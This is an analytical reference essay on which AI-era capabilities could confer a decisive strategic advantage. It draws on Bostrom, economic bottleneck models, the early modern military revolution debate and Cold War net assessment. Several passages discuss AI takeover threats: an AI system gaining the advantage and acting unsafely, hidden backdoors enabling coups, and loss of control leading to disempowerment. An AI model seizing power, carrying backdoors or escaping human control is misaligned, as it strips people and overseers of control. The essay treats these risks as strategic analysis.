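# Which AI-era capabilities could confer decisive strategic advantage, and how to identify them in time

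## What decisive strategic advantage means, and what it is for a factor to be decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people and what might follow if one project built them well ahead of everyone else. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the idea's history, traces it back to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and so on. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the United States and China would race for control of such machines. President Trump's AI Action Plan later described a "race to achieve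 global dominance in artificial intelligence".

Many people in governments and AI laboratories now assume that whoever leads the AI race would gain a lasting advantage. They disagree about where it would come from. Some point to chips, others to electricity, data, speed of deployment or capable institutions. To test any of these claims, an analyst has to know what "decisive" means and what would make one of AI's many inputs the decisive one.

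### Bostrom's definition, part by part

Whether an actor meets Bostrom's definition depends on the period and on its rivals. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the discussion site EA Forum. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any task people can), suggests that an actor at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Perhaps no level N exists at which AI beats everyone still at level N−1, though advocates of racing seem to imagine one. If none does, a count of one side's chips or power stations tells us little about its advantage unless we also know what the other side has.

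Domination also differs from destruction and, according to the EA Forum entry, may be much harder to achieve, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from every present and future attack. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) includes this requirement in its definition, which calls for effective countermeasures against all possible moves by opponents. Probably no state has ever met that standard against all its rivals at once.

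Bostrom distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from using it. An actor that uses it fully forms a singleton, his term for a single agency at the highest level of world decision-making, strong enough to solve major global coordination problems. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) puts the two steps on separate branches of a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must combine to produce a disaster. In this model, a catastrophe occurs only if an AI system gains the advantage and then acts unsafely with it.

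The early Cold War shows why the distinction matters. For some years only the United States had usable atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers favoured a preventive war. Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll. Even with such a war, the United States might not have been able to dominate the world. One reader of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

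*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes that an actor has the advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. A pathogen that killed 99% of humanity might then count as an advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. The proposal fits the way real governments behave, but a single verdict on ability and will would be hard to keep current, because will can change with an election or a crisis, while stocks of chips and power plants change over years. It is therefore better to ask about ability first. Bostrom had a further reason to separate the two questions. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he contends that much of what restrains people would not restrain an artificial system. For example, such a system might stake everything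 it has on an even chance of doubling it, a bet people hesitate to make.

### Weaker notions with similar names

People often mistake a claim about a modest advantage for a claim about a decisive one. The most modest kind is a first-mover advantage, which Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, defines as an initial, time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. Military superiority goes further, since the superior side would expect to win a war, though its likely losses might keep it from starting one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the term "decisive military advantage" for a still stronger position, which requires a leap in military capability that is too abrupt for rivals to match and that undermines existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones.

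Economic dominance rests on resources rather than force. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that feedback widens until the follower can no longer contest it, and distinguishes this capacity from any political intent to exploit it. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) introduces "major strategic advantage" for advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An actor could have a major strategic advantage without being close to domination, for example if its attack would ruin both its enemy and itself.

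### Who could hold it

Most writers picture a state holding the decisive strategic advantage, but even this case is only vaguely understood. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions what the advantage would look like for a national project, how intelligent the AI would have to be, which weapons would be decisive, and whether extreme persuasion could secure the advantage without violence.

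A bloc of countries could also hold a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that a coalition of US-aligned democracies would win the AI race and then press other countries into a non-proliferation regime. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes a less warlike version, in which the leading countries in a joint international AI project, run under an enforceable treaty, would hold the advantage together.

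A company's position is more precarious. In the same essay's example, a laboratory's secret drone swarm is useful only while the state does not know about it. Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it, and expected that governments would want to take control themselves if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. States face a similar problem internally. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system, perhaps through a hidden backdoor, turns it against the government that paid for it.

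The last candidate holder is an AI system itself, the case that Barrett and Baum modelled. Great capability would not be enough, because a holder must also be able to act as a single agent. KatjaGrace notes that all the copies of an AI program might together outperform humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners direct different copies to different ends.

### Three expectations

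Amadori and colleagues sorted expert statements about AI into three doctrines, which cover most of the debate if the third is defined somewhat more loosely. On the *dominance* view, the first actor to build superintelligent AI uses it to speed up both AI research and weapons development, so its lead grows until it can easily disarm everyone else. On the *loss of control* view, most of those forecasts about speed and power are right, but no one will be able to control the superintelligent AI, so extinction or permanent disempowerment is likely. On the third view, AI takes over a great deal of human work without overturning the order of states. The main strategic claim of this view is *ordinary diffusion*, meaning that the technology spreads as earlier ones did and rivals catch up.

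Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for diffusion in a guest passage in KatjaGrace's summary. He wrote that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and that it usually sells its technology because the technology is worth more at larger scale. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that the team need not outproduce the world if it could target the world's armies, or steal. Christiano replied that a rich firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to rob others without serious repercussions. His argument is strong against small teams but much weaker against a superpower, which starts with a large share of the world economy and so needs a far smaller rise in productivity.

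Whether the outcome is dominance or diffusion, then, depends largely on how abruptly capability rises and how large the leader is at the start. For the outcome to be dominance rather than loss of control, the builders must also keep control of the system, and an abrupt rise makes that harder. *Against racing to AGI* and Katzke and Futerman both argue that the speed that might open a decisive gap also makes it more likely that no human actor ends up in charge of the system.

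### When a factor binds

Arguments about chips or electricity usually begin with a shortage. The simplest model of a shortage treats output as the minimum of several inputs. Suppose a country owns chips that need 10 gigawatts (GW) to run, but has power for only 8 GW. Its working capacity is min(10, 8) = 8 GW. Another gigawatt of power would bring idle chips into use, while more chips would add nothing because there is no power to run them. Power is the *binding factor*, meaning the input whose shortage currently limits results, so that more of it raises output most and more of the others adds little. Sytsma uses the word in the same sense for hardware, which binds when a physical limit caps the use of AI regardless of economic incentives or plans. Once the country has added 2 GW of power, any further power is useless without more chips.

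Real inputs are seldom so rigid. Engineers can run chips at lower power, or spend more computation to make up for poorer data. Economists capture this with the constant-elasticity form

Y = (Σ aᵢxᵢ^r)^(1/r)

where Y is output, xᵢ is the amount of input i, and the weights aᵢ add up to one. The number r, which is at most 1, governs how easily one input can stand in for another. The usual measure of that ease is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). As r falls towards minus infinity, σ falls to zero and the formula turns back into the minimum.

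The formula also gives an exact measure of how strongly each input binds. If input i rises by 1%, output rises by sᵢ per cent, where

sᵢ = aᵢxᵢ^r / Σ aⱼxⱼ^r

These shares add up to one. For example, suppose two inputs have equal weights and r = −4, and are present in amounts 1 and 2, in units chosen so that equal amounts make a balanced set. Then 1⁻⁴ is 1 and 2⁻⁴ is 1/16, so the scarcer input's share is 1/(1 + 1/16), or about 94%, and the plentiful input's share is about 6%. Output is about 1.17. Doubling the plentiful input raises output to 1.19, a gain of under 2%, while doubling the scarce one raises it to 2, a gain of 71%.

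With easier substitution the bottleneck loosens and then disappears. The inputs below stay at 1 and 2, with equal weights.

| Elasticity σ | r | Share of the scarcer input | Output | Output if the plentiful input grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 94% | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 0.61 | −0.64 | 61% | 1.36 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 41% | 1.46 | no ceiling |
| infinite | 1 | 33% | 1.5 | no ceiling |

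If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between two inputs is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much of the other is added. Above 1 there is no such limit, and a side that lacks one input can make up for it with enough of the other. Much of the dispute over whether AI could rapidly improve itself is about whether σ is above or below 1 for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this kind of function to research, with compute (processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres) and cognitive labour, human or artificial, as the inputs. If the two are complements, with σ below 1, a fixed stock of chips will soon limit how much a million artificial researchers can achieve.

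*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the table's elasticity of 0.61 to calibrate its model of AI research. In that model, human researchers can be the scarce input because AI can do only some of the tasks. Even with abundant compute, research cannot exceed L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is the number of researchers and α is the share of tasks AI can do. When AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about six times what the researchers could do unaided. When it can do 90%, the ceiling is about 370 times. How tightly a scarce input limits output can therefore change greatly even if its supply stays the same, because the technology requires less of it.

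### From binding to decisive

A shortage that limits output does not by itself give anyone power over others. The four-part test below is meant to identify what else is needed. A factor is decisive only if all four statements are true of it. The test is a working tool made for this reference, not an established method.

1. It binds: more of it would raise the relevant output by more than a similar increase in anything else.
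2. The rivals hold unequal amounts of it.
3. The side with less can neither obtain it nor replace it in time.
4. It converts into economic or military power over that side.

"The relevant output" has to be specified, because a factor may limit one activity and not another. Compute might limit the training of new models while the habits of ministries and firms limit their use. Katzke and Futerman allow that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from leading in its development. In that case, the factor to watch would be the one that limits use rather than the one that limits research.

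Identifying a capability "in time" means identifying it before the leader has finished converting it into a decisive advantage. If a leader needs five years to turn extra computing into better weapons, a rival that can build the same computing capacity in two years will catch up before the leader has those weapons. If the leader needs only six months, the same two-year delay could be long enough for it to gain a decisive advantage.

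Suppose the country with chips for 10 GW and power for 8 has a rival in the same position. Power binds both of them. Each would gain from more of it and might well call electricity the key to the AI race, but neither has an edge over the other. If the first country finds another 2 GW, it can run a quarter more computing than its rival, and the factor is now unequal as well as binding. But if the rival can buy and connect generators within a year, while the leader needs several years to get anything of military use from the extra computing, the advantage is still only a lead. Electricity would be decisive only if something kept the rival from buying the generators, and from getting the same results with less power, until the leader had finished turning its extra computing to military use.

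## What historians learned from arguing over the military revolution

Between 1500 and 1800, European armies grew enormously, a few heavily taxed states came to dominate the continent, and Europeans seized large parts of the rest of the world. Many historians attribute this to a *military revolution*, a change in warfare large enough to alter states and the ranking of powers. After seventy years of argument, historians still disagree about what drove it, even though they know how events turned out, and some deny that it happened. An analyst who says that chips or electricity will decide the AI race has to say so before the result is known.

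### From drill to cannon to credit

The debate began with a lecture that Michael Roberts, a specialist on Sweden, gave in Belfast in January 1955. He argued that between 1560 and 1660, Dutch and Swedish commanders replaced huge squares of pikemen with thinner lines of smaller units, which fired in salvos to get more out of their firearms. Men needed long drill to fight this way. Since the state had paid for that drill, rulers began to keep standing armies instead of sending the men home after each campaign. Disciplined troops also let commanders run several armies at once, which took more men. These larger, permanent forces needed money, supplies and officials on a new scale. Jeremy Black's *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?* sums up Roberts's conclusion that the modern art of war made the modern state both possible and necessary.

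Two decades later, Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, checked this chain of causes against the Spanish army, which Roberts had contrasted with the reformers, and found some steps out of order. Armies had started growing before the Dutch reforms, so the reforms could not have started the growth. Charles V, the Holy Roman Emperor, already had 55,000 men when he besieged Metz in 1552, before the birth of Maurice of Nassau, the Dutch commander whom Roberts credited with the new drill. Spain had 86,000 men in Flanders in 1574, when Maurice was six. The Spaniards also already had small companies, plenty of musketeers and a system for training recruits in garrisons, and their supposedly outdated troops routed the Swedes at Nördlingen in 1634.

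Parker agreed that the growth of armies was real and revolutionary, but he attributed it to cannon. From the 1430s guns could bring down the high, thin walls of medieval towns. Italian architects responded with low, thick walls and projecting bastions, a design they had fully worked out by the 1520s. Besiegers could no longer batter and storm a town protected by such an artillery fortress. They had to encircle it and starve it, which took many men, and in the 1530s armies began to grow.

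Much else had to be in place before armies could grow. Swiss pikemen had shown in the 1470s that infantry could beat armoured knights, and a pikeman's equipment cost little more than a week of his wages, so the supply of knights no longer capped the size of an army. Even so, about fifty years passed before armies grew much. After the first burst they stopped growing until the 1580s, because no government could mobilise, pay and supply more men. An army of 50,000 on the march needed 50,000 loaves a day, and outside Italy no roads could carry it.

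Above all, governments needed credit, because none could pay for a long war out of current taxes. Spain borrowed against its revenue up to ten years ahead, at 7% or less, and still left its soldiers unpaid for so long that mutiny became routine. The Dutch spent an average of 13 million florins a year on their war with Spain in the 1620s and 19 million in the 1640s, without a single mutiny or financial crisis. In an emergency they could borrow a million florins at 3% in two days. Parker attributed this to the wealth of Amsterdam and to a government that always repaid on time.

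His estimates of armed forces, in thousands of men, show how unevenly the growth fell:

| | 1470s | 1550s | 1590s | 1630s | 1650s | 1670s | 1700s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 20 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| France | 40 | 50 | 80 | 150 | 100 | 120 | 400 |
| Dutch Republic | – | – | 20 | 50 | – | 110 | 100 |
| Sweden | – | – | 15 | 45 | 70 | 63 | 100 |

In a 1988 book, Parker extended the argument to the sea and to other continents. He argued that competition between European states produced warships and methods of fighting that let small numbers of Europeans defeat much larger societies. In *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, Parker (2022) restates the claim, writing that by 1775 Europeans controlled over a third of the world's land and dominated all its oceans.

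Clifford Rogers, a medievalist, divided the single revolution into several. According to Cushing's *The Military Revolution Debate*, a review of the essays Rogers collected in 1995, Rogers placed an infantry revolution in the 1330s, one in guns between 1420 and 1440, one in gun carriages between 1450 and 1470, and one in fortification in the 1520s. An administrative revolution ran from the middle of the fifteenth century. Rogers borrowed from evolutionary biology the idea of punctuated equilibrium, in which short bursts of change interrupt long periods of stability. Parker has since adopted the idea and now dates effective siege guns to the 1430s, artillery fortresses to the 1520s, larger field armies to the 1540s and musket volleys to the 1590s. He argues that all four first came together at the battle of Lützen in 1632.

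Black argued that the major changes came either in the Middle Ages or after 1660, and that Roberts had picked a relatively quiet century in between. On Parker's figures, the French army doubled between the 1550s and the 1650s, then quadrupled in the next fifty years, which supports the later date. Historians had often credited the military revolution with creating the stable, centralised monarchies of the late seventeenth century. Black argued instead that political stability came first, and that rulers who had settled with their nobles could then afford bigger armies.

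### Testing the links

Each of these chains implies something scholars can check. If artillery fortresses drove the growth of armies, for example, besieging forces should have grown because the new walls took more men to besiege. John Lynn, a historian of the French army, looked for this effect in France. He first had to establish the army's size, since governments often counted men who existed only on paper. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, historians used to put the peak under Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister until 1642, at 125,000 men, but recent work suggests 70,000 to 80,000 in the field and a total below 125,000 even with garrisons included. Parker's table gives 150,000 for the same period. Lynn nevertheless confirmed that the army grew dramatically over the century.

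He then examined the fortresses, including their geometry, the length of the lines that besiegers had to dig around them, the size of the forces on each side, how long sieges lasted and how many casualties they caused. He concluded that the economy, politics and strategy did more than fortress design to enlarge the army. Parker replied that fortresses also needed large garrisons, so they could swell an army even if besieging forces stayed the same size. Simon Adams, another contributor to Rogers's collection, agreed that garrisons multiplied, but attributed this to armies' need after the Reformation to occupy hostile territory as well as fight. Parker's point is fair, but the size of the garrisons does not settle the matter, because either explanation would lead us to expect more men in them.

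*State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) compares the tax revenues of the two sides in 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the side with more revenue won less than half the time, and a larger advantage did not help it. After 1650, its chances rose with the size of its advantage, up to three times those of the poorer side. Across the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue ratio raised the probability of victory from about 55% to 63%. Population made no systematic difference.

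This is good evidence that the side with more revenue tended to win after 1650, but weaker evidence that revenue had become more important. Only 38 of the battles in the main regressions date from before 1650, against 215 afterwards. The estimated effect of a revenue advantage is 0.45 for the early battles and 0.62 for the later ones. The reported statistics imply standard errors of about 0.39 and 0.33, so the difference of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.5 and could easily be due to chance. Even the later effect is significant only at the 10% level. Gennaioli and Voth say they are looking for correlations that fit their theory and are not trying to identify causes.

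Gennaioli and Voth's more distinctive prediction is that as money comes to matter more in war, cohesive states invest in taxation, while divided states, which find it harder to centralise, give up. When money matters little, rulers have little reason to build a tax system that a luckier neighbour may capture. The data fit this prediction, though they cover only 17 states. Gennaioli and Voth counted how often a state's tax revenue fell relative to wages from one fifty-year period to the next. After 1650, the frequency of such falls rose from 12.5% to 33% for divided states and from zero to 12.5% for more cohesive ones.

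Revenue alone may not explain military success either. Inkstick's *Monetary Policy by Other Means Part II* describes research by Gary Cox and Mark Dincecco, who used early modern wars to test whether credible budgets improve military performance. They argue that rulers fought more successfully when someone could hold them accountable for their spending. That fits Parker's account of the Dutch, whose lenders trusted them.

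### Why Europe, and was it really ahead?

Explaining why France overtook Spain is a different problem from explaining why Europeans, rather than the Chinese or Ottomans, built the first global empires. The second explanation requires a decisive factor that other regions lacked. Gunpowder doesn't qualify, because the Chinese invented it. Competition between states, a common answer, has a similar problem, because other parts of Eurasia also had frequent wars.

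The economic historian Philip Hoffman asked what kind of competition improves weapons. His article *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) treats war as a tournament in which rulers learn by doing. In a simple version, two rulers fight for a prize worth P. Each pays a fixed cost b to take part and a further cost cᵢ for each unit of military effort zᵢ. The cost cᵢ is low if he can raise taxes without much resistance. His chance of winning is his share of the total effort. If each ruler chooses the effort that maximises his expected gain, total effort comes to

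z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

and the ruler with the higher cost, c₂, can expect to gain

P(c₁/(c₁ + c₂))² − b

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and taking part costs 10. If a unit of effort costs each ruler 1, total effort is 50 and each expects to gain 15. If it costs the second ruler 3, he expects to lose 3.75, so he stays out and no contest takes place.

In Hoffman's model, weapons improve with total military effort, because armies that fight more learn more. Rapid progress therefore requires frequent wars over valuable prizes, between rulers who can raise money cheaply and at similar cost, fight with gunpowder weapons rather than older ones, and can freely copy each other's improvements. Hoffman argues that western Europe met these conditions for centuries and that the rest of Eurasia did not. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a review of his 2015 book, explains that China had low taxes and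 its main enemies were nomads, so it spent less on its navy and invested in gunpowder only intermittently. Because evenly matched rivals copy each other, they cannot easily gain a lasting lead over one another in this model, but as a group they gain one over everyone else.

Jason Sharman, a scholar of international relations, denies that there was much of a gap to explain. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he points out that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features that supposedly made European armies superior at home, such as their size and drill. He argues that, before the Industrial Revolution, these expeditions succeeded by finding local allies and above all by deferring to powerful non-Western rulers. *What Military Revolution?* (Jacob, 2022) gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who defeated the Aztecs with large numbers of their disaffected subjects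 and neighbours. Another example is the British East India Company, which began as one of several competitors in India, recruited local soldiers and attacked its opponents one at a time.

Parker and Black had already clashed over this. In *On Diversity and Military History* (2003), Black wrote that he was wary of single-cause explanations. Elsewhere he had denied that Europeans dominated the early modern world at all. Parker objected that Black could say so only because he treated the conquistadors as unique and naval success as a separate matter. In 2022 Parker conceded that he should correct his "blinkered view" of European exceptionalism, but held to his main claim. Abián Cubillo, a Spanish historian, partly defended Parker in *Una visión global sobre la Revolución Militar*, noting that Sharman takes his definition of the military revolution from Parker's older work.

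Parker's case is stronger at sea. Even Jacob, who wants to abolish the concept, accepts that new naval technology made European expansion possible. Sharman's case is stronger for land warfare in Asia before the late eighteenth century. Parker's figure of a third of the world's land is less informative than it seems, because it includes Siberia and most of the Americas. A count by population would give much less weight to those regions and much more to the great Asian empires, most of which still governed themselves.

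The Ottoman record suggests that what eventually changed was revenue. Gennaioli and Voth reproduce estimates that give the Ottomans 140,000 soldiers and sailors in 1550, more than twice as many as England or France. Spain's light cavalry copied Turkish tactics in the same century. By 1780 the Ottomans still had only about 150,000 men, while Russia had 427,000. Between 1500 and 1780 the tax take per head rose in England from 1.5 to 15.5 times a day's urban wage, and in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. The Ottomans had guns throughout, but by the end they had far less revenue than their rivals.

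### Mistakes in method

Some of the disagreement comes from thin evidence. But historians also reasoned in ways that would mislead an analyst of any technology.

Historians were drawn to the most visible innovations. Cannon, bastions and drill manuals survive, while a lower interest rate is recorded only in a ledger. Roberts gave great weight to Dutch musketry, but Parker points out that the countermarch, in which ranks fired in turn and withdrew to reload, had limited value until better muskets arrived. I. A. A. Thompson, a historian of Spain, found that the main pressure on the Spanish military budget came from dividing infantry into small units, which needed more salaried officers, rather than from guns or fortresses. This was partly because he left out fortifications, which towns and lords paid for. Even so, a historian looking for the technology that transformed warfare would have overlooked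 officers' pay.

Historians also worked backwards from the winners. Someone who knows that Sweden rose and Spain declined will look to Swedish tactics for the explanation, and may not notice that Sweden's four great victories in the Thirty Years' War failed to end it. Accounts of world history show the same habit. Black (2023), in *Global Military Transformations*, complains that historians have fitted military change to a story of modernisation in which everyone else is late. Black, in *European Warfare 1494-1660 and the Military Revolution*, adds that focusing on a few core armies distracts from places such as eastern Europe and the British Isles, where warfare developed in its own way. The remedy is to ask what the losers had. If they had the same drill or cannon, these cannot explain the result by themselves.

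Historians also made the subtler mistake of treating complements as rivals. Much of the debate seems to be about whether fortresses, drill, taxes or bureaucracy deserves the credit. But an army needs recruits, bread, pay and officers together. A government with 200,000 recruits and money for 50,000 will field about 50,000. If a new tax then lets the army grow, the tax will seem to be the cause, though it would have achieved nothing without the recruits. There is no correct way to divide credit among such inputs, so it is more useful to ask which one was short at the time. Parker's own evidence is a better guide to this than his emphasis on fortresses. Armies stopped growing from the 1540s to the 1580s, and again for most of the eighteenth century, although governments still knew how to build bastions. Each time, some other input was limiting their size, and growth resumed only after governments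 found more of it. Parker later compared war and society to the two strands of a double helix, which is close to admitting that neither came first.

Finally, the answer depended on the starting date. The drilled infantry of the Dutch and Swedes looks new if the story begins in 1560, as it does for Roberts, but looks like an improvement on methods Italian states already used if it begins in the fifteenth century. Stephen Morillo, in a chapter of Black's volume, suggests that one could extend the Middle Ages to the Industrial Revolution, in which case there may have been no early modern revolution to explain. The end date matters just as much. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a History News Network interview with Hoffman, gives his figure that Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914. Parker's figure for 1775 is a third, so more than half of the conquest came in the last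 140 years, when Europeans had steamships and factories as well as the gains of the military revolution.

Macgregor Knox and Williamson Murray proposed a way to date such changes without choosing a period first. They used it for revolutions in military affairs, a narrower idea about sharp rises in military effectiveness. They imagined moving a commander to a later battlefield and asked whether he would understand what he saw. A battalion commander of 1914 would have been lost on the Western Front in 1918, but one from 1918 could have grasped the principles of war in 1940. Parker applies the test to Lützen and concludes that a veteran of the 1550s would have struggled there, while the generals of 1632 could have followed the opening battles of 1914. The test is good at showing when fighting changed, but it cannot show who gained, since both armies at Lützen fought in the new way.

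### Cannon, fortresses and credit under the four-part test

None of the three main candidates passes the test in every place and decade.

Siege artillery met the test for decisive advantage between about 1430 and 1500, against opponents who had neither comparable guns nor walls that could resist them. Strong walls had been the chief obstacle to conquest, so attackers most needed a way to break them. French guns helped drive the English out of most of France in the 1430s and 1440s. In the 1480s Ferdinand and Isabella brought almost 180 siege guns against the Muslim kingdom of Granada, and strongholds that had held out for centuries fell within about a decade. The guns led quickly to conquest because an attacker who breached a town's walls usually captured the town. The advantage disappeared among the great powers because by 1500 every major European state had a powerful artillery train. Two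 decades later the Italians had perfected a fortress that could withstand such artillery, so a threatened state no longer needed to match its enemy's guns.

The artillery fortress constrained armies only in certain landscapes. On the plains of Lombardy, Hungary and the Low Countries, a few large towns controlled the countryside, and whoever held them held the region. Where such fortresses were absent, as in most of Germany or the British Isles, armies went on fighting battles. The fortress was too expensive for poorer rulers, but the design spread quickly among those who could pay. Its main weakness as a source of dominance was that it gave its owner very little power over anyone outside the range of its guns. It could, however, deny victory to a stronger enemy. After 1572 the towns of Holland and Zeeland used their defences to resist the richest monarchy in Europe until it was exhausted.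 A capability of this kind can stop someone else's advantage from becoming decisive without giving its owner a decisive advantage.

Public finance has the best claim of the three, at least after about 1650. It was the binding constraint, because governments ran out of money before they ran out of men or weapons. It was also very unequal. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to a twentieth in 1780. Rivals could see what the successful states were doing and still fail to copy it, because the obstacle was political. Polish reforms failed because the assembly of nobles had to agree unanimously, and France went on hiring private tax collectors until the Revolution. Governments could also readily turn money into soldiers, ships and the ability to keep fighting. Poland's neighbours partitioned it out of existence. In India, the East India Company's financial resources gave it an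 edge over states whose military reforms came too late, though it still needed Indian soldiers and divided opponents to use that edge.

Even finance gave a state only a temporary advantage over comparable powers. Dutch credit kept a small republic among the great powers for decades, but its methods depended on habits that another trading nation with a strong parliament could learn. England, which had fought three naval wars against the Dutch between 1652 and 1674, adopted these methods soon after the Dutch leader William of Orange took its throne in 1689. With the Bank of England and a parliamentary guarantee behind its loans, it soon kept 90,000 men in the field overseas.

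## How net assessment compares rivals

Unlike historians of the military revolution, American defence planners in the Cold War had to compare rivals before the outcome was known, and they hoped to avoid the war that would have settled the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some of them developed *net assessment*, a long-term comparison of how rivals would interact that covers trends, asymmetries and organisational behaviour as well as counts of forces. An *asymmetry* is a difference in kind between rivals' assets, aims or habits that comparing like with like by number would miss. The assessment is "net" because it studies both sides together, whereas intelligence agencies usually studied only the enemy and planners concentrated on their own forces.

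The Pentagon set up the Office of Net Assessment in 1973. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He ran the office until January 2015 (Department of Defense, 2026).

### Why Marshall distrusted force counts

Seven years before he became director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, Marshall complained in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966) that most estimates of military power were only tables of men and weapons. The Institute for Strategic Studies in London, for instance, published a yearly survey of each country's divisions, ships, bombers and budget, and left readers to judge the balance. Marshall called such tables an evasion because they don't show how one country's forces would fare against another's. In 1940, for example, Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that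 were about equal to its own.

He argued that a country has military power only relative to a particular opponent, in a particular situation. He doubted that if A is more powerful than B, and B more powerful than C, then A must be more powerful than C. Suppose A's navy can blockade B, which imports its food, B's army can overrun its neighbour C, and C's submarines can cut off A's trade. No single ranking of the three would then correctly predict the outcome of every war between them.

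Marshall preferred a measure that some analysts had tried in Asia. They drew lines on a map to show how far from home the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied. Even on the difficult northern frontier of India, the points where the two countries could support equal forces lay well inside the continent, although many people assumed that China would have the advantage anywhere near its borders. Roads, ports and railways mattered as much as the number of soldiers.

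### The steps of an assessment

Marshall never set out a fixed procedure for net assessment. In an August 1972 memorandum, written while he was at the National Security Council, he described it as a careful comparison of weapons, forces and policies, including doctrine, training, logistics and procurement. He intended it to diagnose problems and left recommendations to others. Still, his papers and the office's later work suggest a usual order of steps.

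The analyst first chooses which competition to assess. The office wrote separate assessments of the nuclear balance, the balance in central Europe and the balance at sea, because an advantage in one might matter little in another.

The analyst next examines trends on both sides, over as many years as the data allow. Armed forces change slowly because earlier decisions have already committed most of each year's budget to people and programmes. Marshall thought this inertia made forecasts feasible for about four or five years. Beyond that, knowing what weapons a rival has today helps less and less, and the analyst has to understand how its organisations make decisions.

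Military planners have a strong habit of matching a rival's forces instead of looking for asymmetries. Marshall observed that when an opponent bought bombers, American planners tended to ask for more bombers rather than better air defences. He called this the "symmetry syndrome" and attributed it to peacetime incentives. Matching the enemy's weapons type for type spares planners an uncertain calculation of who would win and lets them concentrate on protecting their budgets and their officers' careers. A government that builds a data centre whenever a rival does may be doing the same thing.

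The analyst also has to find out how the rival measures the balance. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates insisted that no attack could begin without moving ground forces forward. Each side spent the conference trying to persuade the other. Marshall pointed out that they could have traded, with the Soviets watching ground forces in western Europe and the West watching Soviet missiles. Nobody proposed this, apparently because everyone assumed a fair agreement had to be symmetrical.

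Published doctrine is a poor guide to what a rival believes. Soviet military journals were stagnant in Stalin's last years, even as the country started its atomic, missile and air defence programmes. In the mid-1950s, debate was lively but the forces changed very little. Marshall also warned against treating a Soviet tank marshal's hostility to rockets as a personal opinion when the officer was speaking for the tank forces in a fight over resources.

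The analyst then uses scenarios to compare the two sides, working through how a range of possible wars might go and deciding how much weight to give each. Such calculations usually assume that both sides fight equally well, but Marshall thought that real wars were full of human error, misguided doctrine and "stodgy planning". In a RAND planning game, teams designing future American and Soviet forces consistently scrapped obsolete weapons faster and spent more on research and new equipment than real governments did. RAND analysts made a similar mistake when they expected the Soviets to move their bombers to safer bases deep inside the country. They had not allowed for the influence of the bases the Soviets had already built near the border.

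An assessment ends with a short list of problems and opportunities for leaders. A rival's predictable mistakes can be opportunities, and the office's most famous study was about a very expensive mistake.

### How much was the Soviet Union spending?

The burden of defence is the share of national output that it takes:

burden = defence spending / gross national product (GNP)

Neither number was known for the Soviet Union. Its government published a defence budget, but the figure was far too small to pay for the forces visible in satellite images. The CIA therefore counted the weapons, troops and bases, estimated what each would cost, and added up the costs. A CIA article on the value of such work describes an early success in 1962, when the agency's economists estimated that Soviet gold reserves were much lower than commonly believed. This showed that Moscow faced a harder choice between military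 and civilian spending than people had thought.

Until the mid-1970s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent 6–8% of its GNP on defence. Marshall found this hard to believe. The United States was spending about the same share of a much larger economy, yet the Soviet Union was keeping up with it and had more men under arms. He pressed the agency to look again. In 1976 it raised its estimate to 11–13%, after learning that Soviet weapons cost about twice as many roubles as it had assumed. Its estimate of the size of Soviet forces had not changed, but the factories that equipped them were much less efficient than it had thought.

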